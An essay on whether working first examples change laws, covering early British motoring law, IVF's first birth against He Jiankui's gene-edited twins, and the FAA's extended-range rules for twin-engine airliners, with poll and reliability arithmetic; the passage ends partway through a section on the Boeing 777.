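The drive came up in the Commons on 26 August 1895, when John Cumming Macdona asked the new minister, Henry Chaplin, whether he knew about it. Macdona was interested in the fuel cost, a halfpenny an hour, and how it could help farmers taking produce to market. He did not mention the horses, according to Hansard. He also wrongly believed that Ellis's car had won the Paris to Bordeaux race, when it was only of the same design as Émile Levassor's car, which led that race. Another member asked whether the rules allowed advertising through parliamentary questions. Chaplin promised to consider the subject together with his predecessor's Bill.

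When that Bill returned in 1896, Harris called it a legacy from the previous government and cited the use of such vehicles on the Continent and in America. He admitted that officials had drafted it "in the dark" because they had no experience of light locomotives in Britain. He spoke nine months after Ellis's drive and six months after the Tunbridge Wells show. According to Hansard, the Board of Trade had agreed to send an inspector to a motor exhibition in February. Officials still had not learned enough from these events to know what weight limit to set.

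In the Commons on 30 June 1896, Chaplin argued that England was far behind other countries and that foreigners held the main patents. He predicted a great new trade, many jobs and cheaper transport for farmers. A. J. Mundella said he had seen cars running in France with "freedom from accident". In Hansard's report of the debate, nobody mentioned Ellis or Tunbridge Wells.

No one complained about frightened horses either. If a demonstration had settled that objection, it was more likely the daily traffic of Paris than a single drive through Hampshire. British horses had also had thirty more years to get used to traction engines. Most of the remaining objections were about who would lose out, so a car that ran perfectly would not have answered them. Dr Tanner, an Irish MP, spoke up for London's cabmen. J. Daly feared for Irish horse breeders, and members with county interests feared that heavy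 vehicles would ruin rural roads at the ratepayers' expense.

Tanner also claimed that a car cost £250 and was bound to break down within a fortnight. The price was about right, since Salomons's Peugeot had cost £270. The Koosens took nine days to start their new car, and it lost a tyre two weeks after that. No British demonstration had yet given Tanner much reason to think cars were reliable.

Lobbying is more likely than the drive to have helped change the law. Salomons founded the Self-Propelled Traffic Association, which held its first meeting in December 1895 and sent 56,000 campaigning letters. Sale concludes that the campaign worked, and Harris did acknowledge pressure on both governments. But the letters came after the first Bill, so at most they helped the second one pass. Some of the campaigners also stood to make money. Harry Lawson, a company promoter, had bought the British rights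 to Daimler's engine patents, which were worth little while the law limited cars to walking pace.

The British case therefore gives some support to the claim that a working example elsewhere changes minds. French cars convinced ministers that the technology worked and that horses could tolerate it. They also gave ministers a commercial motive, because every year of delay helped foreign manufacturers. The speeches mix these two arguments so thoroughly that it is hard to say whether the first would have been enough alone.

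### A higher limit and more rules

The *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* exempted vehicles weighing less than three tons from the old restrictions and treated them as carriages. It set a speed limit of 14 mph and allowed the Local Government Board to lower it. The Board reduced it to 12 mph. Each vehicle needed a lamp at night and a bell or similar device to warn of its approach. In 1865 the Earl of Carnarvon had objected that engines might puff smoke in a horse's face, and the Act required that these vehicles give off no smoke or visible vapour except by accident.

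The weight limit was a compromise. Both governments had first proposed two tons, the Lords doubled it, and members worried about roads wanted it reduced again. Speed was harder to settle. Reckless coachmen were usually charged with "furious driving", which one MP said the police judged partly by how hard the horse was working. They could not judge a car that way, so he wanted a fixed limit of 14 mph. Others preferred ten, and one suggested a limit halfway between the two, according to Hansard for 30 July 1896. Nobody cited the speeds at which Ellis and the others had already driven on British roads.

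The Act came into force on 14 November 1896, and about thirty vehicles, including Ellis's Panhard, set off from London for Brighton in celebration. The run began with the ceremonial tearing up of a red flag, 18 years after Parliament had dropped the flag requirement from national law.

Some of the old problems remained after the law changed. The index of *Motors and Motor-Driving* lists demonstrations by the Automobile Club to get restive horses used to motors. The club also organised the Thousand Miles Trial of 1900, which Macdonald describes as the first large demonstration of motor vehicles. The change in the law four years earlier had made such a trial legal at practical speeds. So many cars finished that the trial was far better evidence against Tanner's complaint about breakdowns than a 56-mile drive could have been.

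As cars became common, the police took them more seriously. Macdonald contrasts the fines that Koosen and Elliot paid, a shilling and sixpence, with the £10 fines of 1902, when disguised policemen were timing drivers over measured miles. He took the change as proof that the car was there to stay. The higher fines and speed checks also suggest that drivers routinely ignored the speed limit.

The *Motor Car Act 1903* raised the speed limit to 20 mph and made it an offence to drive recklessly, negligently or at a speed dangerous to the public in the circumstances. It also required owners to register their cars and drivers to hold licences. Britain did not introduce a driving test until the 1930s, although Ellis had once taken one in Paris. Registration was of little use when cars were so rare that everyone in a village knew who owned each one. Once there were thousands of cars, the police needed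 a way to trace drivers who sped off. This problem arose only when large numbers of people were driving, so the demonstrations of 1895 could not have revealed it.

### The steam coaches of the 1830s

Britain had working motor vehicles sixty years earlier. A steam coach, pictured in Harmsworth's book, ran daily between Paddington and Harrow in 1833, and inventors such as Goldsworthy Gurney and Walter Hancock built other steam carriages. The builders expected complaints about smoke and noise, so they burned coke and muffled the exhaust. But the turnpike trusts, which maintained the main roads and charged for their use, imposed heavy tolls on steam carriages. Coach owners and railway companies opposed them too. Macdonald describes opponents piling stones on the road or cutting ditches across it to wreck the carriages, even at the risk of killing someone.

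Macdonald believed that these tactics delayed motoring by more than half a century, which is probably an overstatement. He was a motorist writing some seventy years later, with opponents of his own, and he also describes how the railways emptied the old coaching inns. Horse-drawn coaches faced no special tolls or sabotage, yet they lost most of their long-distance passengers to the trains, so steam coaches might well have lost theirs too.

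The steam coaches ran daily in public view, but this did not win them lasting access to the roads. If anything, their success gave their rivals more reason to obstruct them. In 1896 cabmen and horse breeders had similar reasons to object to motor cars, but ministers were thinking about farmers' costs and a new industry that Britain was losing to France.

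## Test-tube babies and gene-edited babies: two first births with opposite results

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Oldham, England, on 25 July 1978. Within about a year, the public body that had refused to fund the research behind her birth was keen to fund such work. Forty years later, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. China imprisoned him and then made what he had done a specific crime.

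### Objections before the birth

In IVF, sperm fertilise an egg in a laboratory dish, the embryo grows there for a few days, and a doctor places it in the woman's womb. Fallopian tubes normally carry eggs to the womb, but Lesley Brown's were severely deformed, and several operations had failed to clear them, according to *The beginning of becoming a human*. Her doctors used the single egg she released naturally that month. They timed its collection by testing her urine every two or three hours, as *The Evolution of In Vitro Fertilization Practices in Saudi Arabia* describes.

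Some scientists had doubted that human IVF could work. According to *Species Choice and Model Use*, researchers had produced live rabbits by IVF in 1959 and later succeeded with rodents, but had failed with livestock, monkeys and apes. *Sir Robert Edwards (1925–2013)*, a memoir by a younger colleague, describes a 1974 congress at which Edwards, the physiologist behind the project, showed photographs of human embryos he had grown. An eminent Cambridge professor remarked on the way out that the embryos were all dead.

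Most of the published criticism was about ethics. LeRoy Walters reviewed it for the Ethics Advisory Board, an American government panel, and ranked twelve issues by how often writers raised them. The risk to the child came first, the moral status of the embryo second, and whether the method was unnatural only ninth. His paper appears in the board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979).

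The first of these objections was empirical. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, said there would be "a lot of mistakes" and that people would have to accept infanticide. The second was mostly about principle, but partly practical. Two critics pointed out that Edwards and his partner had lost about 200 transferred embryos before Lesley Brown's pregnancy. Walters thought a better success rate would partly answer them, and that fertilising one egg at a time and freezing the others unfertilised would avoid much of the need to discard embryos. But neither change would satisfy someone who believed each embryo was already a person, because doctors would still discard the abnormal ones.

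### Why the Medical Research Council refused

In February 1971 Robert Edwards, of Cambridge University, and Patrick Steptoe, a gynaecologist in Oldham, applied for long-term support from the Medical Research Council (MRC), then the main British funder of medical research. The MRC turned them down. Johnson, Franklin and colleagues (2010) examined the archives for *Why the Medical Research Council refused Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe support*, and found that the refusal was more complicated than the usual story of a conservative establishment rejecting two mavericks.

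The council had been keen at first and had offered both men jobs at its new research centre in London, with staffed laboratories and 20 beds, according to the researchers' own summary for the Progress Educational Trust. Edwards preferred to stay in Cambridge, so the two men had to compete with other applicants for a grant. Cambridge had no academic department of obstetrics and gynaecology, and some referees worried about treating patients so far from hospital support.

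Nearly all the referees thought limiting births was more important than treating infertility. One warned against "a major emphasis on techniques for augmenting fertility", in a comment reproduced in lecture slides published by the Nobel Prize (2018). The referees also regarded embryo transfer as an experiment on healthy women rather than a treatment, so they held it to a high standard of safety. They feared it would produce deformed babies and wanted to see it work in primates first. Only one raised the moral status of the embryo.

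Publicity also counted against the applicants, because the referees strongly disapproved of scientists arguing their case in the newspapers. Edwards had responded to criticism from colleagues with a campaign of public education, as Johnson (2011) recounts in *Robert Edwards*.

A healthy baby would be evidence about safety and would show that embryo transfer could treat infertility, but it could not show that infertility deserved funding more than contraception did. Edwards and Steptoe continued with private funds, and the council kept to its refusal for eight years.

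### Turning a newborn into evidence

Everyone involved knew that a disabled child could end the work. *A Baby Named Louise* (Long, 2026) reports that Steptoe and Edwards had the Browns agree in writing, before the embryo transfer, to a test of the fluid around the foetus and to an abortion if it was "abnormal in any way". Doctors carried out more than 60 tests on the newborn in her first days. The family's contract with Associated Newspapers, which owned the Daily Mail, promised the full fee only if the baby was not "significantly malformed or mentally retarded".

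Six weeks after the birth, British television showed a 50-minute documentary, *To Mrs Brown… A Daughter*. Louise appeared naked so that viewers could see nobody was hiding anything. The film also showed her mother bathing her, and Edwards walking in the countryside with his five daughters. Its producer, Peter Williams, told Dow that he had wanted to help the public understand and accept IVF (*Looking into the Test Tube*, 2019). A Guardian critic called the film "uncritical".

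The newspapers were friendly as well. For *'Now She's Just an Ordinary Baby'* (2018), Dow collected more than 140 articles from the national dailies of 1978. Most were happy stories about an ordinary married couple, and few included much about ethics.

Viewers could see that this baby looked healthy, but a sympathetic producer had made the film as advocacy, and the newspaper with the best access had paid for a success story. Scrutiny by other specialists was more reliable. Steptoe and Edwards presented their work to the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, and Roger Short summarized the presentation for the American panel. Short had refereed their proposal for the MRC in 1971 and had called part of it unnecessary.

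### What two healthy babies could prove

The MRC changed its policy after two healthy births from seven pregnancies. By then Watson's prediction looked doubtful, but the births provided very little evidence about smaller risks.

Suppose 3% of ordinary newborns have a serious defect, and an observer thinks IVF is equally likely to be harmless or to leave half of IVF babies with such a defect. A healthy baby is 1.94 times as likely if IVF is harmless (0.97 divided by 0.5), so one healthy birth raises her confidence that it is harmless from 50% to 66%, and a second raises it to 79%. If she instead thinks IVF is equally likely to be harmless or to double the rate of defects to 6%, two healthy babies raise her confidence only to 52%. Researchers would need to examine roughly 250 babies to have a good chance of detecting a doubling.

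The agreement about abortion weakens the evidence further, because there would probably have been no birth to report if the test during pregnancy had found an abnormality. Louise Brown's health was therefore better evidence that IVF with screening could produce a healthy child than evidence that embryos grown in a dish usually develop normally.

The MRC's change of mind was still defensible, because paying for research is different from declaring a treatment safe. It now called IVF an "experimental therapy" and wanted to make sure doctors performed it safely. In 1971 its referees had seen IVF only as an experiment. The births made it hard to deny that IVF was also a therapy, and a treatment can justify risks that an experiment alone cannot. Oddly, the MRC did not support follow-up research on IVF pregnancies, as Martin Johnson pointed out in Medical Xpress' *Why the MRC didn't fund research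 that led to the birth* (2010). Such research could have found a small increase in birth defects.

### Did the public change its mind?

Gallup polled Americans between 4 and 7 August 1978, less than two weeks after the first IVF birth. Of those polled, 93% had heard of the baby, 60% favoured the procedure and 27% opposed it. When Gallup asked people to imagine being married and unable to have a child, 53% said they would be willing to use IVF.

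The wording of Gallup's question probably increased support. Gallup told people that opponents found the operation "not natural", while supporters liked it because it let a husband and wife have a child. Gallup did not mention birth defects or discarded embryos, the two objections ethicists raised most often.

Support for IVF was 75% among people who could explain the procedure and 53% among the rest. Gallup concluded that understanding was key to people's attitudes. But people who understood the procedure were also more likely to have been to college, and 74% of the college-educated were in favour, compared with 30% of those who had only been to grade school. Explaining IVF to sceptics might therefore have changed few minds.

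In the same few days, the pollster Louis Harris surveyed 1,501 American women for Parents magazine. Of these women, 52% approved of the procedure, and 85% thought it should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children. Yet 63% would have banned it until further testing had established its effect on birth defects, and only 24% wanted it available immediately. Most of the women, then, approved of the procedure but did not think one healthy baby had proved it safe.

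Neither survey can show that the birth changed anyone's mind, because the pollsters had not interviewed the same people, or even used the same question, before it. The usual evidence of earlier hostility is a 1969 Harris poll in which, according to popular histories, a majority of Americans said test-tube babies were against God's will. But that question is very different from one about helping a childless couple, and nine years of social change separate the polls.

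The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against genetically modified babies, argues that the public reacted to IVF with fascination and approval in 1978, and calls the story of early hostility a rewriting of history. It is responding to commentators who often say that the public will get used to designer babies as it got used to IVF. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR* also concludes that the loudest critics, some of whom sent the Browns vicious hate mail, did not represent most Americans.

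They are right about August 1978, but by then the public had heard the good news of Louise Brown's birth. The sociologist Bernard Barber told the American panel that before the birth only small, knowledgeable elites had paid attention. If he was right, most people had no firm opinion for the birth to change, and the first thing they learned about IVF was that it had produced a healthy girl.

Approval of IVF grew later. In Australia, support for using it to help infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001, according to *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*. In 2024, 82% of Americans called IVF morally acceptable and 10% called it wrong, according to Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*.

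Opinion about discarding embryos seems to have changed much less. In 1978, 45% of the women Harris surveyed would have let doctors fertilise several eggs and discard all but one, and 40% would not. In 2024, 49% of American adults thought it moral to destroy frozen embryos left over from IVF, and 43% disagreed. The questions and samples differ, so small differences between the two polls are not meaningful. But healthy births do not address the objection to discarding embryos, and Americans were still almost evenly divided on it after 46 years and millions of healthy children.

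### Embryos in Parliament

In 1982 the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend policies on fertility treatment and embryo research. The committee took evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 submissions from the public, according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*. Its July 1984 report accepted IVF and proposed allowing licensed research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation.

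Most members of both Houses who spoke about the report that autumn opposed embryo research, and many used arguments from the abortion debate. In December the MP Enoch Powell introduced a bill to ban the creation or use of human embryos for any purpose except helping an infertile woman to become pregnant. The Commons backed it by 238 votes to 66 in February 1985, but it later ran out of time. Powell's exception suggests how far the argument had moved since 1978, because even the leading opponent of embryo research was prepared to allow IVF treatment.

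Scientists needed another argument for embryo research. They found one in testing IVF embryos for inherited diseases before placing them in the womb, which doctors now call preimplantation genetic diagnosis. In a British poll of April 1985, support for embryo research rose from 32% to 51% when the pollsters asked about research that would help eliminate genetic diseases.

Edwards had helped to show in 1968 that embryo testing worked in rabbits, but few doctors had pursued it in humans. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) argues that politics changed this. Powell approved of testing embryos and challenged scientists to name the projects that his bill would stop. Work on human embryo testing picked up sharply from 1986. A team led by Robert Winston in London announced the first pregnancies five days before the decisive Commons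 vote of 1990. As with Evelyn Ellis's drive through Hampshire, a proposed law helped to bring about the demonstration that people later credited with changing the law.

Winston thought the announcement had decisively altered opinion in Parliament, but he was not neutral. By then, supporters of research had been lobbying for more than five years, with several disability charities on their side, and the profession had set up a voluntary licensing body, so MPs could see how regulation might work. The pregnancies probably helped, but nobody can say how many votes they won.

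The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 largely followed Warnock. It allowed licensed research on embryos for up to 14 days and created a regulator to oversee clinics and laboratories. The public widely accepted IVF, but *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats genome-editing* reports that British law still prohibits placing an edited embryo in a womb.

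### No federal money in America

The United States never reached a comparable settlement. A draft federal rule of 1973 proposed a moratorium on IVF research until scientists had shown its safety in primates as far as possible. The final rules of 1975 dropped the moratorium but required the Ethics Advisory Board to review every proposal for federal money. In 1979 the board found such research ethically acceptable under certain conditions. The government did not act on this advice, and the board ceased to exist the next year. Because the rules still required the board's review, IVF research could not receive federal money.

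Congress removed the requirement for review in 1993, but since 1996 it has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos. The main reason is the politics of abortion, which Louise Brown's good health did not change. Researchers also lacked clear public support. In a 1978 Harris poll, 50% of women opposed federal spending on test-tube baby research and 42% supported it.

The treatment spread anyway through private clinics that charged patients directly, and more than a million American babies have been born through IVF since 1985. The same first birth led to public funding and a national regulator in Britain, but to a largely private industry in America.

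### He Jiankui's twins

On 25 November 2018, MIT Technology Review revealed that a team in Shenzhen was trying to create gene-edited babies. He Jiankui then announced on YouTube that twin girls, whom he called Lulu and Nana, had been born. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, and cells often make small errors when repairing the cut that disable the gene. A change made in an embryo can reach every cell, including the eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit it.

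He had targeted CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. Some people are born with 32 letters missing from both copies of this gene, and they strongly resist infection. The girls' father had HIV and their mother did not.

Three days after the news broke, He Jiankui showed his data at a conference in Hong Kong. Scientists who examined his slides saw that neither girl had the natural 32-letter deletion. One twin seemed to have changes that would disable both copies of the gene. The other still had a normal copy, so she could probably still catch HIV. The edits also appeared to differ between cells, so a test on a few cells from an embryo might miss some of them. No journal has published the work, and no independent team has published an examination of the children.

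American opinion does not explain why this birth ended so differently from Louise Brown's. March of Dimes/Harris Research's survey *America* (1992) found that 84% approved of changing human cells to stop children inheriting a usually fatal disease, although only 42% approved of doing so to raise intelligence. A later poll, STAT and Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The Public and Genetic Editing, Testing, and Therapy* (2016), found mixed views on changing the genes of unborn babies. The scandal evidently did not turn most Americans against the idea, since about seven in ten favoured editing to prevent a fatal or incurable inherited disease in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in December 2018, weeks after He's announcement.

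But He had not prevented such a disease. Clinics can already wash sperm to remove HIV before fertilisation, so a father with the virus can have an uninfected child without editing. The edit was meant to protect the girls from catching HIV later in life, which people can avoid in other ways. It also carried risks, since people without a working CCR5 gene are more likely to become seriously ill from West Nile virus. Lesley Brown, by contrast, had no other way to conceive.

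Both teams went ahead against the advice of leading scientists, who wanted more research first. But Edwards had published his work in journals and argued for it in public for almost a decade, and he and Steptoe broke no law. He Jiankui told few people and did not register his trial until the month of the announcement. Chinese investigators found that someone had forged the ethical approval, and that other people had taken blood tests in place of the fathers, who had HIV and were therefore barred from fertility treatment in China.

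Openness would still not have shown whether the edit worked or was safe, however. Louise Brown's birth was itself the result that IVF was meant to produce, but a healthy edited girl looks exactly like a healthy unedited one, and no doctor could ethically expose her to HIV to test the edit. Harm from an unintended cut in her DNA might appear only in middle age, or in her children. Repeated examinations could reveal some problems, but they would subject her to lifelong scrutiny because of a technology she never chose. Louise Brown experienced a little of this scrutiny as a baby.

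The twins hardly count as a first working deployment, because nobody has seen the edit do what He Jiankui promised. His case is a warning about careless first uses, but it is weaker evidence of how governments would respond to a successful one.

### Tighter rules

In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court also confirmed that a second woman had given birth to a third edited baby.

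Chinese guidelines from 2003 had already forbidden doctors to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but they set no clear penalties. Partly for that reason, prosecutors charged He Jiankui with practising medicine without a licence. In March 2021 a new article of the criminal law made it an offence to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the most serious cases. In 2024 the science ministry issued guidelines that ruled out any clinical research on heritable editing.

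Elsewhere the law changed less, mainly because it was already strict. Britain had its ban, and since late 2015 the US Congress had used annual budget laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of edited embryos. In a 2020 survey of national policies, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited heritable editing and none that explicitly permitted it. The World Health Organization published a framework for oversight in 2021. The organisers of an international summit in London in 2023 concluded that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time".

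He Jiankui's announcement in 2018 ended a gradual move towards allowing heritable gene editing. In 2017 the US National Academies had suggested that trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict conditions. After 2018, prominent scientists called for a moratorium, and in May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies asked for one lasting ten years.

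### Companies that want to try again

Some investors have drawn the opposite conclusion. At the start of 2026, three American start-ups, Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, were openly pursuing heritable editing. Preventive has raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Its founder, the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington, says it will do laboratory research first and will not start a pregnancy unless it can show that editing is safe. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the company had looked at working in the United Arab Emirates. Permission from one country could be enough for a first birth, even if most others prohibit it.

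These companies talk mainly about preventing inherited disease, which is far closer to what Americans say they would accept than He's project was. But most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already use IVF and choose an unaffected embryo. The test this requires, which Winston's team brought to Parliament's attention in 1990, did not exist in 1978. Editing has a clear advantage only for the few couples who cannot produce an unaffected embryo, such as two parents who both have cystic fibrosis. For them, a child without the disease would be a visible success, as Louise Brown was. Doctors would still need to follow many such children for decades to learn what else the editing had changed.

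## Twin-engine airliners over the oceans

For decades, American rules kept two-engine airliners within an hour's flying time of an airport, which ruled out most direct ocean routes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began extending the limit in steps in 1977, and from 1988 it made the longer extensions depend on a measured rate of engine failure. By 2004, two-engine airliners were making more than a thousand flights a day beyond the original limit.

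### An hour on one engine

In 1936 an airline seeking approval for a route had to show there was a usable landing field at least every 100 miles, according to the FAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985). The 60-minute rule, introduced in 1953, barred twin-engine planes from any route with a point more than an hour's flight from an adequate airport, calculated for still air and one working engine. The rule covered deserts as well as oceans and let the regulator grant exceptions.

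The rule made sense for piston engines. In 1952 they failed about once every 4,000 hours, according to *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013), a legal history of the rule. At that rate, a twin would lose both engines on average once in 8 million flight hours, so a fleet of 200 planes, each flying 2,500 hours a year, would have a double failure every 16 years. More powerful piston engines failed more often, so four modest engines were safer than two big ones. But even the four-engine Boeing Stratocruiser lost engines so often that people called it a trimotor, and three came down in the water after engine and propeller trouble, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Old Faithful*.

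Jet engines proved far more reliable, and in 1964 the FAA exempted three-engine jets from the rule. The rule still applied to twins, but this mattered little until manufacturers built some that could cross an ocean. The Airbus A300 entered service in 1974 and the Boeing 767 in 1982. Flying a 767 from St. Louis to Paris cost $30,000 with 190 passengers, compared with $56,000 for a 747 with 370. The cost per passenger was about the same, but an airline could now use the 767 to serve cities with too few passengers to fill a 747.

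### "A cold day in hell"

When Boeing asked for a change, FAA head Lynn Helms reportedly replied that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he let twin-engine airliners fly long routes over water. DeSantis dates Boeing's approach to 1980, but Helms took over the agency only in 1981, so either the date is slightly wrong or the reply came later.

Helms made a serious argument in 1983 that the main issue was what a twin-engine plane could do on one engine, rather than whether its engines were reliable. After losing an engine, a twin has to descend to altitudes where ice forms. The remaining engine must then keep the plane flying, power its electrical and hydraulic systems, and clear the ice. A thousand uneventful crossings would provide little evidence about this, because the problem arises only after an engine has stopped.

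Boeing responded by proposing extra sources of electrical and hydraulic power, and enough fire suppression in the cargo hold to last until the plane reached an airport. Helms had reportedly changed his mind by the time he left office in January 1984, persuaded by these plans. By the middle of that year, Boeing was testing a 767 with a fourth generator.

Boeing could also point abroad, where A300s had been crossing the North Atlantic and the Indian Ocean since 1976 under a looser limit of 90 minutes at normal speed. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, recommended this limit, and many countries applied it to twins. Yet in 1983, despite seven years of safe flights, an ICAO study group proposed cutting the limit for twins to 60 minutes because the 90-minute figure had no "rationale to back it up". The group later accepted longer flights, but only by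 specially approved aircraft and airlines.

Most pilots' objections to twin-engine flights over the oceans were probably empirical, because the international pilots' federation was willing to accept such flights if someone proved that the engines and other systems were reliable enough. Some opposition sounded more like a matter of principle. A representative of British pilots said that statistics could not hold up against the philosophical argument, because allowing twins to fly these routes was "tantamount to permitting single-engine passenger flights over water". The manufacturer McDonnell Douglas, which had no long-range twin to sell, argued that no economic gain could justify moving too soon.

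### From 75 minutes to 180

The FAA made its first exceptions in 1977, when it let Eastern Airlines fly A300s between New York and San Juan up to 75 minutes from an airport. It also approved a Caribbean route for Air Florida's Boeing 737s. The region had plenty of airports, good communications and mild weather, which made it the easiest place to start. Air Canada began flying 767s from Toronto to Bermuda under a 75-minute limit in December 1983, according to Australian Aviation's *ETOPS Comes of Age*.

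On 1 February 1985 a TWA 767 flew from Boston to Paris, also under a 75-minute limit, while eleven FAA representatives watched the engine readings. As it neared Ireland, another pilot asked over the radio whether both engines were still running. Most passengers didn't know the flight was unusual until the crew told them. "Now they tell me it's a two-engine airplane," a student wrote on a postcard. A Frenchman in first class woke up, asked what the announcement was about, shrugged and went back to sleep. Louise Brown's birth had been front-page news, but the people who needed convincing about twin-engine ocean flights were regulators, pilots and engineers.

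In June 1985 the FAA published a procedure for approving twin-engine airliners to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport. Such flights became known as extended operations, or ETOPS. The FAA approved the aircraft and the airline separately. Each combination of aircraft and engine needed about 250,000 engine-hours of service, though the FAA could accept fewer. The airline needed a year's experience operating that combination.

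According to DeSantis, the 1984 draft of this procedure set a limit on engine shutdowns. But the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) states that the early approvals had no defined reliability standard. Instead, the agency traced the cause of each problem and required a fix. An FAA official admitted being "a little surprised at the frequency of engine problems" in the first six months. In three cases, poor maintenance caused an oil shortage that forced the crew to shut down an engine. Of 13,000 extended flights between May 1985 and December 1986, 21 turned back or diverted.

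The FAA also commissioned an outside review from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A review of extended-range operations by transport aircraft* (Simpson and Ausrotas, 1987). According to DeSantis, the review criticised the agency for never stating clearly how it assessed the risk. It also noted that headwinds could add 20% or more to a 120-minute diversion, while the fire suppression might last only a few minutes beyond the two hours. The FAA did not make airlines practise a diversion on one engine, so the first real test could come with passengers on board. The pilots' union requested the report under freedom of information law, and the FAA resisted for a year before releasing it.

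In December 1988 the FAA raised the maximum to 180 minutes, which brought Hawaii within reach of twins from the mainland. It now set explicit limits on in-flight shutdowns:

- **For 120 minutes:** about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, with a list of fixes that would bring the rate down to 0.02.
- **For 180 minutes:** no more than 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, after a year of operation at 120 minutes.

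American Airlines received the first 180-minute approval in April 1989. Its older 767s had a rate of 0.019 that year, just under the limit.

The FAA tracks each type's shutdown rate worldwide and asks the manufacturers for corrections if the rate rises above the limit (FAA, 2007). If the corrections are not enough, it can withdraw the type's approval. It can also shorten an airline's permitted diversion time or revoke its permission.

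### What 250,000 hours can prove

TWA's flight to Paris took just over six and a half hours, so its two engines ran for a total of about 13 engine-hours. Engines that failed as often as the piston engines of 1952 would have had a 99.7% chance of completing the flight without a failure. The crossing therefore provided almost no evidence about engine reliability. Reaching 250,000 engine-hours would take about 19,000 such flights.

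An engine with a true rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours would average 5 shutdowns over 250,000 hours, and one with a rate of 0.05 would average 12.5. Under the Poisson formula, the worse engine would have 5 or fewer only about 1.5% of the time. So an engine that has 5 shutdowns in 250,000 hours is very unlikely to have a true rate as high as 0.05.

The engine's true rate could still be somewhat worse than 0.02. An engine with a true rate of 0.03 would have 5 or fewer shutdowns about 24% of the time. With five shutdowns, we can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.042. A good engine can also fail the test by chance, since one with a true rate of exactly 0.02 would have more than 5 shutdowns 38% of the time. This is a good reason to keep counting shutdowns after approval, because a large fleet soon collects millions of hours.

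The FAA could learn how often engines failed without any plane flying far from an airport, because an hour of engine use on a domestic flight counts as much as one over the Atlantic. It then used that failure rate to calculate how dangerous the longer routes would be.

The rate is less useful for judging small airlines. In the FAA's example, an airline has ten twins that each fly ten hours a day, for a total of 73,000 engine-hours a year. A single shutdown gives this fleet a rate of 0.014 for the next twelve months, which is above a limit of 0.01. Even if the airline's true rate were half that limit, it would have about a 31% chance of at least one shutdown in a year. The FAA therefore promised not to revoke an airline's approval on the rate alone, and to look at what caused the shutdowns.

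Airlines also argued about what should count as an engine shutdown. Under the 2007 rule, it counts if a pilot briefly switches an engine off and on again, even if the engine then runs normally, but not if the engine's controls relight it automatically.

### Why better engines allow longer diversions

Suppose that each engine fails at a rate $\lambda$ per hour, that failures are independent, and that the plane may be up to $D$ hours from an airport. Either engine can fail first, so the chance of a first failure in any hour is about $2\lambda$. The chance that the other engine then fails during the diversion is about $\lambda D$. The rate of double failures per flight hour is therefore at most about

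$$2\lambda^2 D$$

With the piston engines of 1952 and a one-hour limit, this gives one double failure in 8 million hours, the same figure DeSantis reports.

| Standard | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Longest diversion | Flight hours per double failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piston engines, 1952 | 0.25 | 1 hour | 8 million |
| 120-minute approval | 0.05 | 2 hours | 100 million |
| 180-minute approval | 0.02 | 3 hours | 417 million |
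| Rate achieved later | 0.01 | 3 hours | 1.7 billion |

The risk of a double failure is proportional to the length of the diversion and to the square of the failure rate. Going from 120 to 180 minutes multiplies the risk by 1.5, while cutting the failure rate from 0.05 to 0.02 divides it by 6.25. Together, these changes reduce the risk by about three quarters, even though the plane may be an hour further from land. The FAA later used a similar formula that also accounted for route length, and calculated that halving the failure rate would allow four times the average diversion distance at the same risk.

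The weak point is the assumption that engines fail independently. After one engine stops, the other has to work harder, which could make a worn engine fail too. A single cause can also disable every engine at once, however many there are. An Eastern Airlines jet with three engines nearly lost all of them because mechanics had fitted the same part wrongly on each. Volcanic ash over Alaska severely damaged all four engines of a 747. In 1983 an Air Canada 767 took off with half the fuel it needed, after a mistake in converting units, and had to glide to a disused air base.

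The FAA considered a shared cause that could stop both engines a bigger threat than two unrelated failures. Its precautions included forbidding the same person to work on both engines before a flight and requiring conservative fuel loads. The agency could not tell from the engine shutdown rate whether such precautions were good enough, so it had to judge them separately.

### Approving the 777 before it had flown passengers

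The 250,000-hour requirement put new twins at a commercial disadvantage. They had to spend a year or two on shorter routes, while rival jets with three or four engines could cross the Pacific from the day of delivery. The engine maker Pratt & Whitney lost a sale to Qantas because its new engine had too few hours in service. Boeing wanted the large 777, launched in 1990, to have 180-minute approval on the day it entered service.

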